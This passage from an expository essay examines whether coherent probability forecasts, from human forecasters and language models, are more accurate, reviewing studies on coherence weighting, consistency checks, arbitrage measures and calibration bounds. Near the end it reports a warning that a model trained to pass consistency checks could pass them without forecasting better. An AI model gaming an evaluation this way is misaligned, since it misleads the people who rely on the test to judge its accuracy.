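A model that obeys this equation must also obey the containment rule, but a model can break the equation without breaking the rule. For example, if a model gives 0.3 to a European winner and 0.6 to a German winner given a European one, the product is 0.18. A direct answer of 0.25 for a German winner leaves a gap of 0.42, but it obeys the containment rule because 0.25 is below 0.3. Potash's results therefore don't measure how often these models violate containment.

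Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, comes closer to testing the effect of rewording. One experiment describes a person who hikes every weekend and records the birds he sees, then asks how probable it is that he drives a long-haul truck, that he belongs to a birdwatching club, and that both are true. Relative to the unlikely statement alone, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the combination 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher when asked in separate sessions than when asked together. Even in separate sessions, Sonnet and the high-effort version of Gemini rated the combination below the unlikely statement on average, as the rule requires. But individual items may still violate the rule, and Jhang repeated some questions without rewording the statements.

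A fuller test would use tenders whose records determine the correct probabilities, to show whether 0.5 is too high or 0.3 too low. The tester would first check that the model answers "yes" when asked whether every German company is European. The tester would then ask about the two categories in separate sessions, using the same ten wordings for both and repeating each several times. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) describes how to divide the variation in such data among items, wordings and repeats. Its method requires wordings that keep the task, the answer format and the level of reasoning the same. Asking for a number instead of offering a menu would also avoid option-order effects.

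Potash's calculation needs one change here, because a coherent model's gap in Potash's test is zero, while the containment rule allows the German probability to be any amount below the European one. The tester could instead find violations with five of the wordings and check whether they reappear with the other five. If the violations came only from independent noise, at most about half would reappear. A real difference between 0.5 and 0.3 is 0.85 in log-odds, so it would reappear almost every time, even with as much noise as Gemini's.

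The views then predict different results:

- **Resemblance:** the violations reappear, but go away when the tester removes the German documents and rail standards from the tender.
- **Unfaithful reasoning:** the violations reappear, and the model's written reasons favour Germany by applying a different standard in each session. Removing the reasons it cites leaves its numbers unchanged.
- **Noise or ambiguous labels:** half of the violations or fewer reappear, or they stop once the prompt defines "a European company".

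If the violations reappear but don't vary with the description or the stated reasons, the model may have a fixed tendency, such as giving higher probabilities for any question that names a single country. The violations may also come from training text by authors who disagree.

The third view makes no prediction about the cause, but the result would affect what a bettor can do. If violations persist when the question is reworded, the bettor can make the same two bets on every similar contract. Even if the violations are only noise, a company that sets a new price for each request is exposed, because a bettor can keep asking until the German price happens to exceed the European one. Averaging many answers before posting a single price would remove most of that opportunity, but not the persistent violations.

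## Whether coherent human forecasters are more accurate

A forecaster can violate the containment rule and still come close to the truth. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how often this happens in people. Many of them use the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's distinction between coherence and correspondence as standards for judgment. Coherence is how well a judgment fits the person's other judgments and the rules of logic and probability, and correspondence is how well it matches the facts. For forecasts, correspondence means accuracy. As Dunwoody explains in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making* (2009), Hammond thought that researchers' conclusions about people's competence depend on which standard the researchers use.

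### Professionals and detailed scenarios

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts from companies, universities and research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second event is a special case of the first, but its average estimate was 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the first. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few high answers.) Participants also rated a 30% fall in American oil consumption together with a dramatic rise in oil prices as more probable than the fall alone, at 0.36% compared with 0.22%.

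These violations reduce accuracy very little. The two countries did not suspend relations in 1983, so a forecast of 0.47% has a Brier score of about 0.00002, and a forecast of 0.14% scores about 0.000002. Both scores are excellent, but the first forecast is more than three times the second, which would matter to someone selling insurance against the event. The experiment also can't show whether incoherent analysts forecast worse than coherent ones, because each analyst saw only one version of the question.

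The political psychologist Philip Tetlock found a related problem when experts "unpack" a broad possibility into detailed scenarios and judge each one. As support theory predicts, the scenarios' probabilities tend to add up to more than the probability given to the broad possibility. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reports that this happened more to experts who drew on many different ideas than to those committed to one big idea, even though the first group forecast more accurately. Considering many possibilities can therefore improve accuracy while reducing coherence.

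*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) cites earlier experiments in which students judged the risk of terrorism. The probabilities the students gave for an attack by al-Qaeda and for an attack by anyone else added up to 2.4 times the probability they gave for a terrorist attack.

Mandel and colleagues then tested 50 British intelligence analysts on a puzzle with a known answer. A detained man belonged to one of four tribes, two friendly and two hostile. The analysts learned how large each tribe was, how common twelve characteristics were in each, and which of those characteristics the man had. Half of them used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique that intelligence agencies teach to reduce bias. Their probabilities for the four tribes added up to 1.77 on average, compared with 1.54 for the other analysts. When the analysts judged only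 whether the man's tribe was friendly or hostile, the two groups' totals were 0.95 and 0.98. All six questions were on the same page, so the analysts did not have to remember earlier answers.

In this puzzle, incoherent answers had to be inaccurate. The correct probabilities add up to 1, so four answers that add up to 1.54 must be off by at least 0.135 on average. The average error in that group was 0.21.

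### Giving coherent people more weight

Incoherence can be detected before the outcome is known, which makes it useful for combining many people's forecasts. In coherence weighting, each person's weight in the combined forecast depends on how incoherent their forecasts are.

Suppose two analysts estimate the probability that a German company will win a signalling contract, that a French company will win it, and that either will win it. The first analyst gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The second gives 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. If only one company can win, the first two numbers should add up to the third. The second analyst's do, but the first analyst's add up to 0.7, which is 0.3 too high.

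The next step is to find the coherent set of probabilities closest to each person's answers. For the first analyst it is 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, which spreads the correction equally over the three answers. The straight-line distance between the two sets is

d = √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.17.

The second analyst's distance is zero. Each person's weight then falls as the distance grows, for example according to

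weight = e^(−βd),

where a larger β penalizes incoherence more. With β at 10, the first analyst's weight is 0.18 and the second's is 1. The weighted average of their adjusted probabilities for a German winner is about 0.32, whereas a plain average would be 0.35.

This exponential formula comes from *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011). Other researchers set the weights by comparing people with one another. Karvetski and colleagues scale the weights so that the least coherent person in the group gets zero. Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, rank people by coherence, and in the simplest version the second most coherent person gets half the weight of the first. All of these methods work without track records, as long as each person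 gives at least two logically related answers.

### Trials of coherence weighting

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2008), in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, looked for a way to combine forecasts from experts who contradict themselves and skip some questions, which a simple average handles badly. Giving more coherent forecasters more weight made the groups' forecasts about sports and the economy more accurate. Wang and colleagues applied the idea to nearly half a million estimates that about 16,000 people made about the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting significantly improved accuracy over a method that adjusted the forecasts to make them coherent but weighted everyone equally.

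*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) puts the best gains in this line of research at more than 30% over a simple average. But a comparison with a simple average of raw answers can combine the benefit of weighting with any benefit from first making each person's answers coherent.

In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of weighting by adjusting everyone's answers before comparing weighted with unweighted averages. They reanalysed a 2013 experiment by Karvetski and colleagues, in which 58 psychology students gave probabilities for four statements on each of 60 topics. For example, one topic's statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Thirty students went through all the other topics between statements on the same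 topic, while the other 28 rated each topic's four statements in a row.

Collins and colleagues drew random groups of up to 100 from these students, so the same student could appear several times. Among many combinations of formulas and group sizes, the largest reduction that weighting achieved in average absolute error (the distance between the stated probability and the truth) was 21.4%, so a forecaster using the method for the first time should expect less. Averaging could not cancel out the students' errors, because the truth was always 0 or 1. If a statement is true and two people give it 0.6 and 0.8, their average of 0.7 is off by 0.3, which is also the average of their individual errors. Weighting therefore had to reduce error by favouring people who knew more.

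Weighting forecasters by coherence helped more when related statements were far apart. A student who knows that Armstrong was the first person on the moon will give consistent answers however far apart the statements are, because each answer comes from the same fact. A student who is guessing can look just as coherent when the statements come one after another, by calculating each answer from the previous ones, but when they are far apart has to remember a number from dozens of questions earlier.

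However, someone who is certain that Aldrin was first on the moon is just as consistent as someone who knows it was Armstrong. So is someone who gives 0.5 to both "Armstrong was first" and "Armstrong was not first". Karvetski and colleagues found that leaving pairs of opposites out of the coherence measure improved accuracy, since otherwise a student who knew nothing could get a high weight by giving 0.5 to both statements in each pair.

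Collins and colleagues also used data from 2,858 people who judged the probabilities of turtles' species and genes on an imaginary island. The question supplied enough figures to calculate the rest with Bayes' rule. The largest reduction in error was 38.0%, but the task partly built in the connection between coherence and accuracy, because Bayes' rule made answers both coherent and correct. Four participants answered 0.5 to everything, which was perfectly coherent but gave an average error of about 0.25. In large groups with severe weighting, such participants sometimes had enough influence to make the group's answer worse.

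Weighting the intelligence analysts by coherence gave slightly worse results than counting them equally. Adjusting their answers to add up to 1 reduced the average error from 0.23 to 0.15, and averaging all 50 adjusted answers equally reduced it to 0.09. Mandel and colleagues suggest that the adjustment had already captured most of the benefit. All the information was in the puzzle, so an analyst's coherence could not indicate extra knowledge of the world, as it might on a question about the moon landing.

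The analysts' improvement after adjustment is not strong evidence of skill either. The same adjustment cut the average error of random numbers by a similar proportion, from 0.33 to 0.21. The correct probabilities were 0.08, 0.15, 0.46 and 0.31, so a person who ignored the evidence and gave each tribe 0.25 would have had an average error of 0.135. Those four answers are coherent, and their error is lower than the typical analyst's even after adjustment.

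### Tests that predict forecasting skill

Other researchers have identified accurate forecasters first and then tested whether they are good at probability. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, sponsored four tournaments in which thousands of people forecast world events. Each year the top 2% became "superforecasters". Mellers and colleagues gave superforecasters, other tournament forecasters and undergraduates five problems that require Bayes' rule.

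In one problem, 10 of every 1,000 engine parts have a crack. A scanner flags 9 of the 10 cracked parts and 10 of the 990 uncracked ones, so the chance that a flagged part is cracked is 9/19, or about 47%. Forty-six percent of the superforecasters came within one percentage point of the right answer, compared with 19% of the other forecasters and 6% of the undergraduates. The superforecasters did better on all five problems, but those who got a problem wrong were usually about as far off as the other people who got it wrong.

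These problems measure whether people can calculate a known answer, not whether their own forecasts are consistent with each other. A superforecaster who solves the scanner problem might still give inconsistent probabilities for two elections. The groups also differed in more than accuracy, since superforecasters worked in teams and some had training in probability, while the other forecasters worked alone without such training.

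*Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) tests the link between coherence and accuracy more directly. It uses the Coherence Forecasting Scale, which is designed to measure how well people understand and apply rules about opposite events, combinations of events and the order that probabilities must follow. In three tournaments with incentives, people who scored higher on the scale also forecast more accurately. The scale explained more of the differences in accuracy than any other personal or demographic measure in the study.

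Still, a coherence test is a substitute for a track record. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021) lists coherence as a predictor of accuracy but reports that past accuracy is consistently the best one. Tests that combine several skills also predict accuracy well. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. In an earlier version, cognitive tasks such as extending patterns, reasoning about probability and updating on new information explained about 40% without any real forecasting questions. That version was better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best ones. If the same is true of the probability tasks alone, they are more useful for spotting poor forecasters than exceptional ones.

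### Evidence against a link

Early studies found no consistent connection between coherence and accuracy. Wright and colleagues concluded in 1994 that differences in people's coherence might not predict differences in their accuracy. Mellers and colleagues list several other studies that found weak connections and describe the two as loosely coupled.

Collins and colleagues argue that the early experiments had samples too small to detect a moderate correlation reliably, and that the researchers averaged people's incoherence in a way that let opposite errors cancel. A person whose probabilities add up to 1.2 on one question and 0.8 on the next would have an average incoherence of zero, the same as someone whose probabilities add up to 1 on both. The accuracy measure squared the errors, so they could not cancel there. Mellers and colleagues add that these studies seldom compared people who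 differed greatly in skill, which also makes a correlation harder to find.

A study by Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) is harder to dismiss because it measured consistency and accuracy on the same beliefs. They asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. The participants estimated how common the cancer is, how often the test detects it, how often the test gives the right result for healthy men, and how likely a man with a positive result is to have cancer. Bayes' rule connects these four numbers. Participants' consistency had zero correlation with how close their estimates were to the medical evidence, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

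One possible explanation is that economists know Bayes' rule, so they can calculate a fourth figure that is coherent with three others even when those three are wrong. Coherence identified knowledgeable students in the moon-landing experiment because it was hard to achieve without knowledge, which may not be true for economists.

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, use the PSA study to argue more broadly that coherence is a poor general standard of rationality. They looked for evidence that incoherence harms people. In 107 articles on circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), they found no case in which anyone had repeatedly taken money from a person with such preferences. They also found 1,036 articles on preferences that change with the method of asking, as when people choose one lottery but set a higher selling price on another. Only four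 of these articles included a test of whether anyone lost money as a result.

People in those four experiments learned quickly. In one, 33% initially reversed their preferences. The rate halved after traders had exploited the reversals for three rounds, and it was below 5% after nine. Arkes and colleagues also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples of harmful incoherence. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look, a study in which people placed hypothetical bets that violated the containment rule.

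Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence of harm doesn't show that incoherence is harmless, since researchers may have assumed the harm without measuring it. Most of the articles they found concern preferences, so they provide little evidence about forecasts. The PSA study does concern probabilities, but it is weak evidence about harm because men's beliefs about the test did not explain whether they had taken it. If those beliefs had so little influence on the decision, making them more coherent could hardly have improved it.

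Their example of beliefs about HIV is more persuasive. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1% probability to the opposite, is coherent. Someone who gives 99.9% to the claim that HIV causes AIDS and 1% to its denial is incoherent, but is far closer to the truth and would make much better decisions about treatment. A coherent set of beliefs can therefore be less accurate than an incoherent one. The claim in the studies of weighting is only that coherent people are more accurate on average for certain kinds of questions.

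### Coherence on which questions?

Much of the disagreement depends on whether researchers measure coherence and accuracy on the same questions. For each topic in the moon-landing data, Collins and colleagues weighted students first by their coherence on that topic, and then by their average coherence on the other 59 instead. The second method improved accuracy far less, and hardly at all when related statements had appeared together. A student can know about the moon landing and nothing about the other topics, so coherence on those topics is weak evidence of accuracy on this one.

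On the turtle island, coherence on one kind of probability did help predict accuracy on another, because both required Bayes' rule. A similar overlap in skills may also explain why the Coherence Forecasting Scale predicts success in tournaments. Forecasters often have to combine base rates, deadlines and conditional events, which is less necessary in a quiz about historical facts. Someone who handles these badly on a questionnaire may also handle them badly on real forecasting questions.

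A person's consistency about the signalling contract may show whether they know something about it, provided they could not easily give consistent answers without that knowledge. Their consistency across many subjects is better evidence of their general ability to reason with probabilities. Neither result implies that someone who rates a German winner as more probable than a European one is wrong about Germany's chances.

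### Differences between people and models

Asking a language model each question in a separate session is like spacing the questions out for people, except that the model has no access to its earlier answers. Consistency should therefore be a better sign of knowledge, since the model can't calculate one answer from another. But a model can also be consistent because it tends to give the same answer, such as 0.5, to every question. Only four of the 2,858 people in the turtle island study did this, but a model with that tendency would do it in every session. Small models that are nearly certain of everything can look just as coherent.

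Coherence weighting also benefits from a crowd whose members know different things. Among thousands of people forecasting an election, some know more about Ohio and others about Florida, and weighting can give each group more influence on the state it knows better. A hundred answers from one model draw on the same training. Some will be more coherent than others by chance, but giving those more weight can't add information the model lacks. Combining different models offers more variety, though models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

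Questionnaires about probability rules may also be less informative about models than about people. A person who solves the engine-part problem has probably learned a method that works on other problems, but a model may have seen many versions of the problem with their solutions. Even a model that has learned to reason well with supplied figures may not do so on questions that depend on memory, as GPT-6.1 Sol's population estimates showed.

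Arkes and colleagues argue that nobody can check all their beliefs for consistency, but this applies only partly to language models. They imagine someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances, or 3,000 beliefs and 4,498,500 pairs. At one pair per second, checking them would take about 156 eight-hour days (the paper gives more than six years). A computer can compare that many pairs of stored probabilities in seconds, so containment violations are easy to find once someone has listed which claims contain which. Checking every combination of claims, rather than every pair, is hard even for a computer.

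The people in those experiments noticed they were losing money and stopped making the costly errors within a few rounds. That finding is less reassuring about models, because a deployed model with fixed weights and no record of earlier bets would offer the same prices to the next trader.

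## Whether consistency checks can stand in for accuracy in models

A tester has to wait until 2035 to score a model's forecasts for that year, but can check today whether the forecasts are consistent with each other. If consistent models were reliably accurate, testers could use this check to judge accuracy without waiting.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed checking consistency on tasks whose answers nobody can verify, either because the model outperforms every human judge or because the outcome lies in the future. In one of their examples, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, since a team can't win without surviving. If it doesn't, at least one forecast is wrong, though we can't tell which from the numbers alone.

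Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. Leela rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), and its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 positions. So a model can be excellent at a task and still occasionally give inconsistent answers.

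GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contradicted themselves much more often when forecasting. The probabilities they gave for an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but the total was off by more than 0.2 in 53% of GPT-3.5's pairs and 11% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 did little better than GPT-3.5 on Bayes' rule, seriously violating it in 59% of cases compared with 69%. Telling GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering reduced its failures on opposites to 3%, but its failures on paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Passing one consistency check is therefore poor evidence that a model will pass another.

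### Ten checks on questions with known outcomes

The forecasting questions in that study had no outcomes yet, so it couldn't show whether consistent forecasters are more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used events from mid-2024 that had already happened, but only after the models' training data ended. Their test had four steps:

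1. They collected 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and used a language model to write 1,000 more from news articles.
2. GPT-4o turned these into sets of logically related questions, such as "Will A happen?", "Will B happen?" and "Will both happen?" Further model calls removed unrelated pairs, such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest, and sets without the intended logical relation.
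3. Each forecaster answered every question separately.
4. The researchers scored each set for consistency and each original question for accuracy, using the Brier score.

The 15 forecasters were based on eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. Most of these models ran both with and without written reasoning, and each version counted as a separate forecaster.

### Measuring a violation with a market maker

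Andrews and Sarkar calculate arbitrage profit assuming fixed prices and a cap on the total stake. Paleka and colleagues imagine a market maker whose prices move as a trader buys or sells, which keeps the profit finite without a cap. A trader who moves an event's price from p₀ to p gains log p − log p₀ if the event happens and log(1 − p) − log(1 − p₀) if it doesn't, using natural logarithms. They measure the size of a violation as the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

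Suppose a subcategory has price a and its parent category has a lower price b. The trader moves both prices to a value p between them. The profit is then

- 2 log p − log a − log b if both events happen,
- 2 log(1 − p) − log(1 − a) − log(1 − b) if neither happens,
- log(1 − p) − log(1 − a) + log p − log b if only the broader event happens.

Raising p increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the guarantee is largest where the two are equal:

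p/(1 − p) = √(ab) / √((1 − a)(1 − b)).

Substituting this p into either of them gives

violation = −2 log(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b))).

The third profit is always larger when a exceeds b, so it doesn't limit the guarantee. Paleka and colleagues derive the formula for two wordings of one question, where the third outcome can't occur, but the formula also holds here.

If a model gives a German winner a probability of 0.5 and a European winner 0.3, the trader moves both prices to about 0.396. The violation is the trader's guaranteed gain, −2 log(0.3873 + 0.5916), or about 0.043. If a European company from outside Germany wins, the trader gains 0.466.

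A set of answers fails if its violation score is at least 0.01, roughly what a forecaster would get for giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite. The contract example is well over this threshold. If the probability of a European winner stays at 0.3, the probability of a German winner has to reach about 0.395 before the pair fails, so the test treats gaps of up to 9 percentage points as possible noise. The test is stricter near zero, where giving 0.04 to the subcategory and 0.01 to the category is enough to fail.

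The researchers also used a "frequentist" measure, which expresses the gap in standard deviations, as if the forecaster had simulated the future many times and counted how often each event occurred.

### Which checks go with accuracy

For each check, the table shows the correlation across forecasters between the average violation and the Brier score. A positive number means more consistent forecasters were more accurate. The last column shows whether a forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything would pass the check.

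| Check | What must hold | Forecasting sites | News questions | Always 0.5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Containment ("Consequence") | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| "And" with "or" | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
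| "And" | P(A and B) is at most P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| "Or" | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| "But" | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Chained conditional | The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
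| Expected evidence | P(A) = the weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

Containment is a weak guide to accuracy here, while the conditional check is a good one. The "and" check, which includes the containment rule for conjunctions, falls between them. However, these results rest on at most 14 forecasters, because Paleka and colleagues excluded those that did worse than always answering 0.5. With 14 independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.51 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.82, and a correlation of 0.92 would have one from about 0.76 to 0.98. The forecasters weren't independent, since many were the same model with and without reasoning.

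Containment may do poorly because a useless forecast can pass it. As the last column shows, answering 0.5 to everything passes seven of the ten checks, including containment. It fails the conditional check, with a violation of 0.069, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 rather than 0.5. A model that stays near 0.5 when it has little information could likewise do well on containment without being accurate. On the frequentist measure, only four checks had correlations above 0.6 on both sets of questions, including all three that a constant 0.5 fails.

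### Better models may simply be better at both

A more capable model may forecast better and also contradict itself less, without either causing the other. To see how much general ability could explain, Paleka and colleagues correlated the forecasters' Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The correlations were 0.55 for the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The ten consistency checks together correlated somewhat more strongly with Brier scores than MMLU did, and the conditional check much more strongly. The containment check's correlation was slightly weaker than MMLU's on the forecasting-site questions and clearly weaker on the news questions.

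The measure of accuracy is also imperfect. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that average Brier scores depend heavily on the mix of questions. In its example, half of a benchmark's questions have a 50% base rate and half concern rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster that always gives the base rate gets a Brier score of about 0.149, and predicting every rare event perfectly would lower it only to 0.125. A different mix could change the ranking of the forecasters, and therefore every correlation in the table.

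### Newer forecasters

The connection has also appeared in newer models. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 across 15 models forecasting stock returns, but that result has the same confound. Comparing a model with itself removes part of the confound. Potash tested seven models and found that larger gaps went with larger errors within each one.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 52,000 forecasting questions made from news articles, rewarding correct answers and well-judged confidence but not consistency. The model became more accurate and better calibrated. On the ten consistency checks, its containment violations fell by 67% on the arbitrage measure and 39% on the frequentist one, although its answers about opposite events became less consistent. Training a model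 to forecast can therefore reduce containment violations, but this experiment doesn't show that reducing violations would improve forecasts.

Language models still give inconsistent probabilities. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, with access to a news search. The test used 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026, along with related questions written by another model. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should sum to 1, but the sum was off by about 0.22 (root mean square). For sets of three or more exclusive and exhaustive outcomes, it was off by about 0.47. Containment failures were much smaller. In chains of increasingly broad events, the probability of an event exceeded that of the next broader one by 0.019 on average, counting pairs without a violation as zero. One attempt to repair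 these forecasts removed every violation but made the Brier score 4% worse, so making even a capable forecaster more consistent can make it less accurate.

### What calibrated answers must satisfy

Correlations describe only the models tested. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) examines what a tester can prove about any forecaster's calibration from its answers alone.

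A forecaster that always gives 0.5 to a German winner and 0.3 to a European one can't be calibrated on both questions, because every German winner is also European. Kato proves the same for answers that vary from contract to contract. If a model's answers to a question are calibrated, their average equals the share of contracts on which the event happens. So if the average for Germany is above the average for Europe, the model is miscalibrated on at least one of the two questions, and the tester knows this before the winners are known.

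The averages also show how large the error must be. Say they are 0.5 for Germany and 0.3 for Europe, and the true shares are g and e, with g no larger than e. The two errors add up to at least

(0.5 − g) + (e − 0.3) = 0.2 + (e − g) ≥ 0.2,

so the calibration error averages at least 0.1 over the two questions. For averages of 0.8 and 0.2, Kato's own example, the bound is 0.3.

The bound can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. If German companies win half the contracts and no other European company wins any, the answers about Germany can be perfectly calibrated, with all the error in the answers about Europe. If European companies win only 30%, and all of those contracts go to German bidders, the error can lie entirely in the answers about Germany. Kato proves in general that, without outcomes or further assumptions, extra questions can't establish that the answers to one chosen question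 are miscalibrated.

The bound also doesn't show that the model is a bad forecaster. If the model rates subcategories above their parents by an average of 20 percentage points, its average calibration error across the two is at least 10 points. A Brier score can't be lower than the square of the average calibration error, so the model's score must be 0.01 or worse, and many excellent forecasters score worse than that.

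### Calibrated answers that break the rule

A violation on a single contract proves much less than a violation on average. In Kato's counterexample, a forecaster always knows whether an event will happen and gives it a probability of 1 or 0 accordingly, but always gives its opposite 0.5. If the event happens half the time, both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, even though each pair of probabilities adds up to 1.5 or 0.5 instead of 1.

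Containment can fail in the same way. Suppose German companies win three of ten contracts, other European companies win two, and non-European companies win five. A model gives "a German company wins" a probability of 1 on the three contracts they win and 0 on the other seven. It gives "a European company wins" 0.5 on all ten, so on those three contracts it rates a German winner as more probable than a European one.

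| Contracts | Winner | Probability of a German winner | Probability of a European winner | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | German | 1 | 0.5 | Violated by 0.5 |
| 2 | Other European | 0 | 0.5 | Satisfied |
| 5 | Non-European | 0 | 0.5 | Satisfied |

Both sets of answers are calibrated, since European companies win five of the ten contracts. The averages are 0.3 and 0.5, as the rule requires. But the model violates containment on three contracts, by an average of 0.15 over all ten. An auditor would be wrong to report that figure as the calibration error, which is zero.

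This could easily happen to a forecaster that searches the news separately for each question. The search about German companies might find a leaked decision that the search about European ones misses. The example also clarifies what Fluri and colleagues mean when they say that one of two inconsistent forecasts must be wrong. The 0.5 is a fine summary of how often European companies win, but it is wrong for someone who has also seen the 1 for a German company. That person should raise the European probability to 1 on those three contracts.

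### Coherent answers that are wrong

The other counterexample is the familiar case of a forecaster whose answers are coherent but miscalibrated. Compare two forecasters on a contract that a German company goes on to win:

| | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| German winner | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Other European winner | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Non-European winner | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Any European winner | 0.9 | 0.3 |
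| Brier score on "German" and "any European" | 0.05 | 0.65 |

Both forecasters pass every possible consistency check, because each column is a probability distribution. Forecaster 2 has swapped the chances of German and non-European companies. If it did this on every contract, a tester who didn't know the outcomes couldn't tell which forecaster was better.

This also suggests why consistency and accuracy tend to go together in practice but don't have to. An error that affects one answer but not the related ones, such as random noise or a missed news story, makes a model less accurate and less consistent, but an error that affects all the answers, such as a false belief that the government has barred foreign bidders, can leave them consistent. If new models become less noisy faster than they lose false beliefs, consistency will become a worse guide to accuracy.

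### Proving miscalibration without outcomes

Kato turned the theory into a test that a company could run on a model in use. An imaginary bettor wagers against the model's answers to related questions about each text. The bettor learns a staking rule from earlier texts, and each stake can depend only on the model's answer to the question being bet on. Kato calculates the profit as if the true label were the worst one for the bettor. The average profit, less an allowance for luck, is a lower bound on the model's average calibration error.

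Four systems classified texts from two public datasets, one with 4 labels and one with 14. Among other things, they were asked whether each label applied and whether it did not. One of the eight planned pairings of system and dataset, Jev with the 14 labels, didn't qualify for the main test after a pilot. In the other seven, the lower bound on average error was above zero, ranging from 0.029 for Jev to 0.194 for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. So Qwen's probabilities were off by at least 19 percentage points on average. The test took between 170 and 1,580 texts to reach its first positive bound.

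The bounds were between about half and nine tenths of the calibration error Kato estimated from the true labels, so inconsistency revealed much of the miscalibration in these systems. A simpler bettor that placed the same stake on a question for every text, which amounts to comparing averages, usually did about as well.

Jev's developer describes it as calibrated and has also advised users not to expect its answers to separate questions to be arithmetically consistent. Kato notes that the two statements are compatible, as the counterexample with opposite events shows. But the positive bound means Jev was not calibrated on this set of questions.

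### What a failure and a pass justify

If a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a German winner and 0.3 to a European winner for a single contract, the user has a reason to reconsider both numbers before acting on either. The inconsistency doesn't show which number to change, or that the model is unreliable on other contracts. If the average probabilities over hundreds of contracts show the same gap, and it is too large to be due to chance, the user can reject any claim that the model is calibrated on both questions.

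Passing the containment check alone is very little evidence that a model is accurate. Passing a broad set of checks, including conditional ones, is some evidence that a model forecasts better than others of its generation that fail them. That evidence depends on how the developer trained the model. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to pass the checks could learn to do so without forecasting any better, in which case a good score would no longer distinguish an accurate model from a merely consistent one.

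## Whether making probabilities coherent makes them more accurate

A user who gets 0.5 for a German winner and 0.3 for a European one can restore the containment rule by changing both numbers to 0.4. This coherent adjustment improves the total Brier score of the two answers whoever wins the contract:

| Winner | Total score at 0.5 and 0.3 | Total score at 0.4 and 0.4 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
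| A German company | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Another European company | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| A non-European company | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

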